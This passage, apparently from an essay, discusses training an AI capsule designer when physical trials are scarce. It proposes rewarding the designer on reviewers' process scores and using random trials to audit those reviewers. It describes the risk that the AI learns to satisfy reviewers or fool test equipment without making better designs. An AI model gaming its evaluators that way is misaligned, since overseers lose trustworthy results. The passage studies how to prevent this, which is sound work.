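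In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues more broadly that AI systems improving only against a company's internal tests will learn to fit those tests, and that they need real-world results to become good at most tasks. The essay is about whether automated AI research could quickly produce superintelligence, and Reed calls its claims "bombastic". Still, the argument applies to an AI designer that learns only from its reviewers, because it could become very good at satisfying them without producing better capsules.

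Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on final results can almost always improve any single measure, and that vision and language research moved toward it for this reason. They also list developing physical technologies among the tasks whose outcomes are relatively easy to access. That description fits a laboratory that tests thousands of recipes a month much better than one that fires ten full-scale shots a year.

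### Using trials to audit the reviewers

A team with few trials can combine the two approaches by rewarding the designer for its process and using trials to check the reviewers:

1. Reviewers examine each proposal, score the steps that led to it and estimate the chance that the design will work.
2. The team trains the AI designer on the reviewers' scores alone.
3. The team freezes a batch of designs and picks some at random for physical trials, mostly from those the reviewers endorsed and a few from those they rejected.
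4. The team compares the results with the reviewers' estimates. If endorsed designs fail too often, it improves the review, the simulator or both.

The designer never receives a reward or penalty for a trial result, so training does not directly favour designs that fool the test equipment. The team should also record which judgement each trial supported or contradicted. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes similar record-keeping for biology, where an AI system would link every result to the hypothesis that produced it while scientists choose the experiments.

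Even ten trials can reveal serious overconfidence. Suppose the reviewers expect 80 per cent of endorsed designs to work, and the team tests ten of them. If the reviewers are right, the team has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer successes, so that result would be good reason to distrust the reviews. If only half of the endorsed designs work, the team would get that warning 62 per cent of the time. If the team instead used the ten trials to audit 3,000 designs at random, it would have a 43 per cent chance of catching nothing.

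Trial results still reach the designer indirectly, because the reviewers change what they reward after a failure. If a shot shows that the tent matters, they may start to reward simulations that include it. The team should be able to justify such a change with physics. If it instead adjusts the review until the endorsed designs match past results, it will overfit the review, as it could overfit a simulator.

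The scheme also loses some good designs. Reviewers may reject a working design because they don't understand why it works, and the designer will then learn to stop proposing similar ones. Trials of rejected designs can reveal such mistakes, but with only two or three a year, the team might wait a long time to find out. A laboratory with thousands of trials has less need to accept that loss. It could train the designer on most of the results and keep several hundred sealed, from trials run on separate equipment, to check whether the designer has learned to make better products or only to pass the test.
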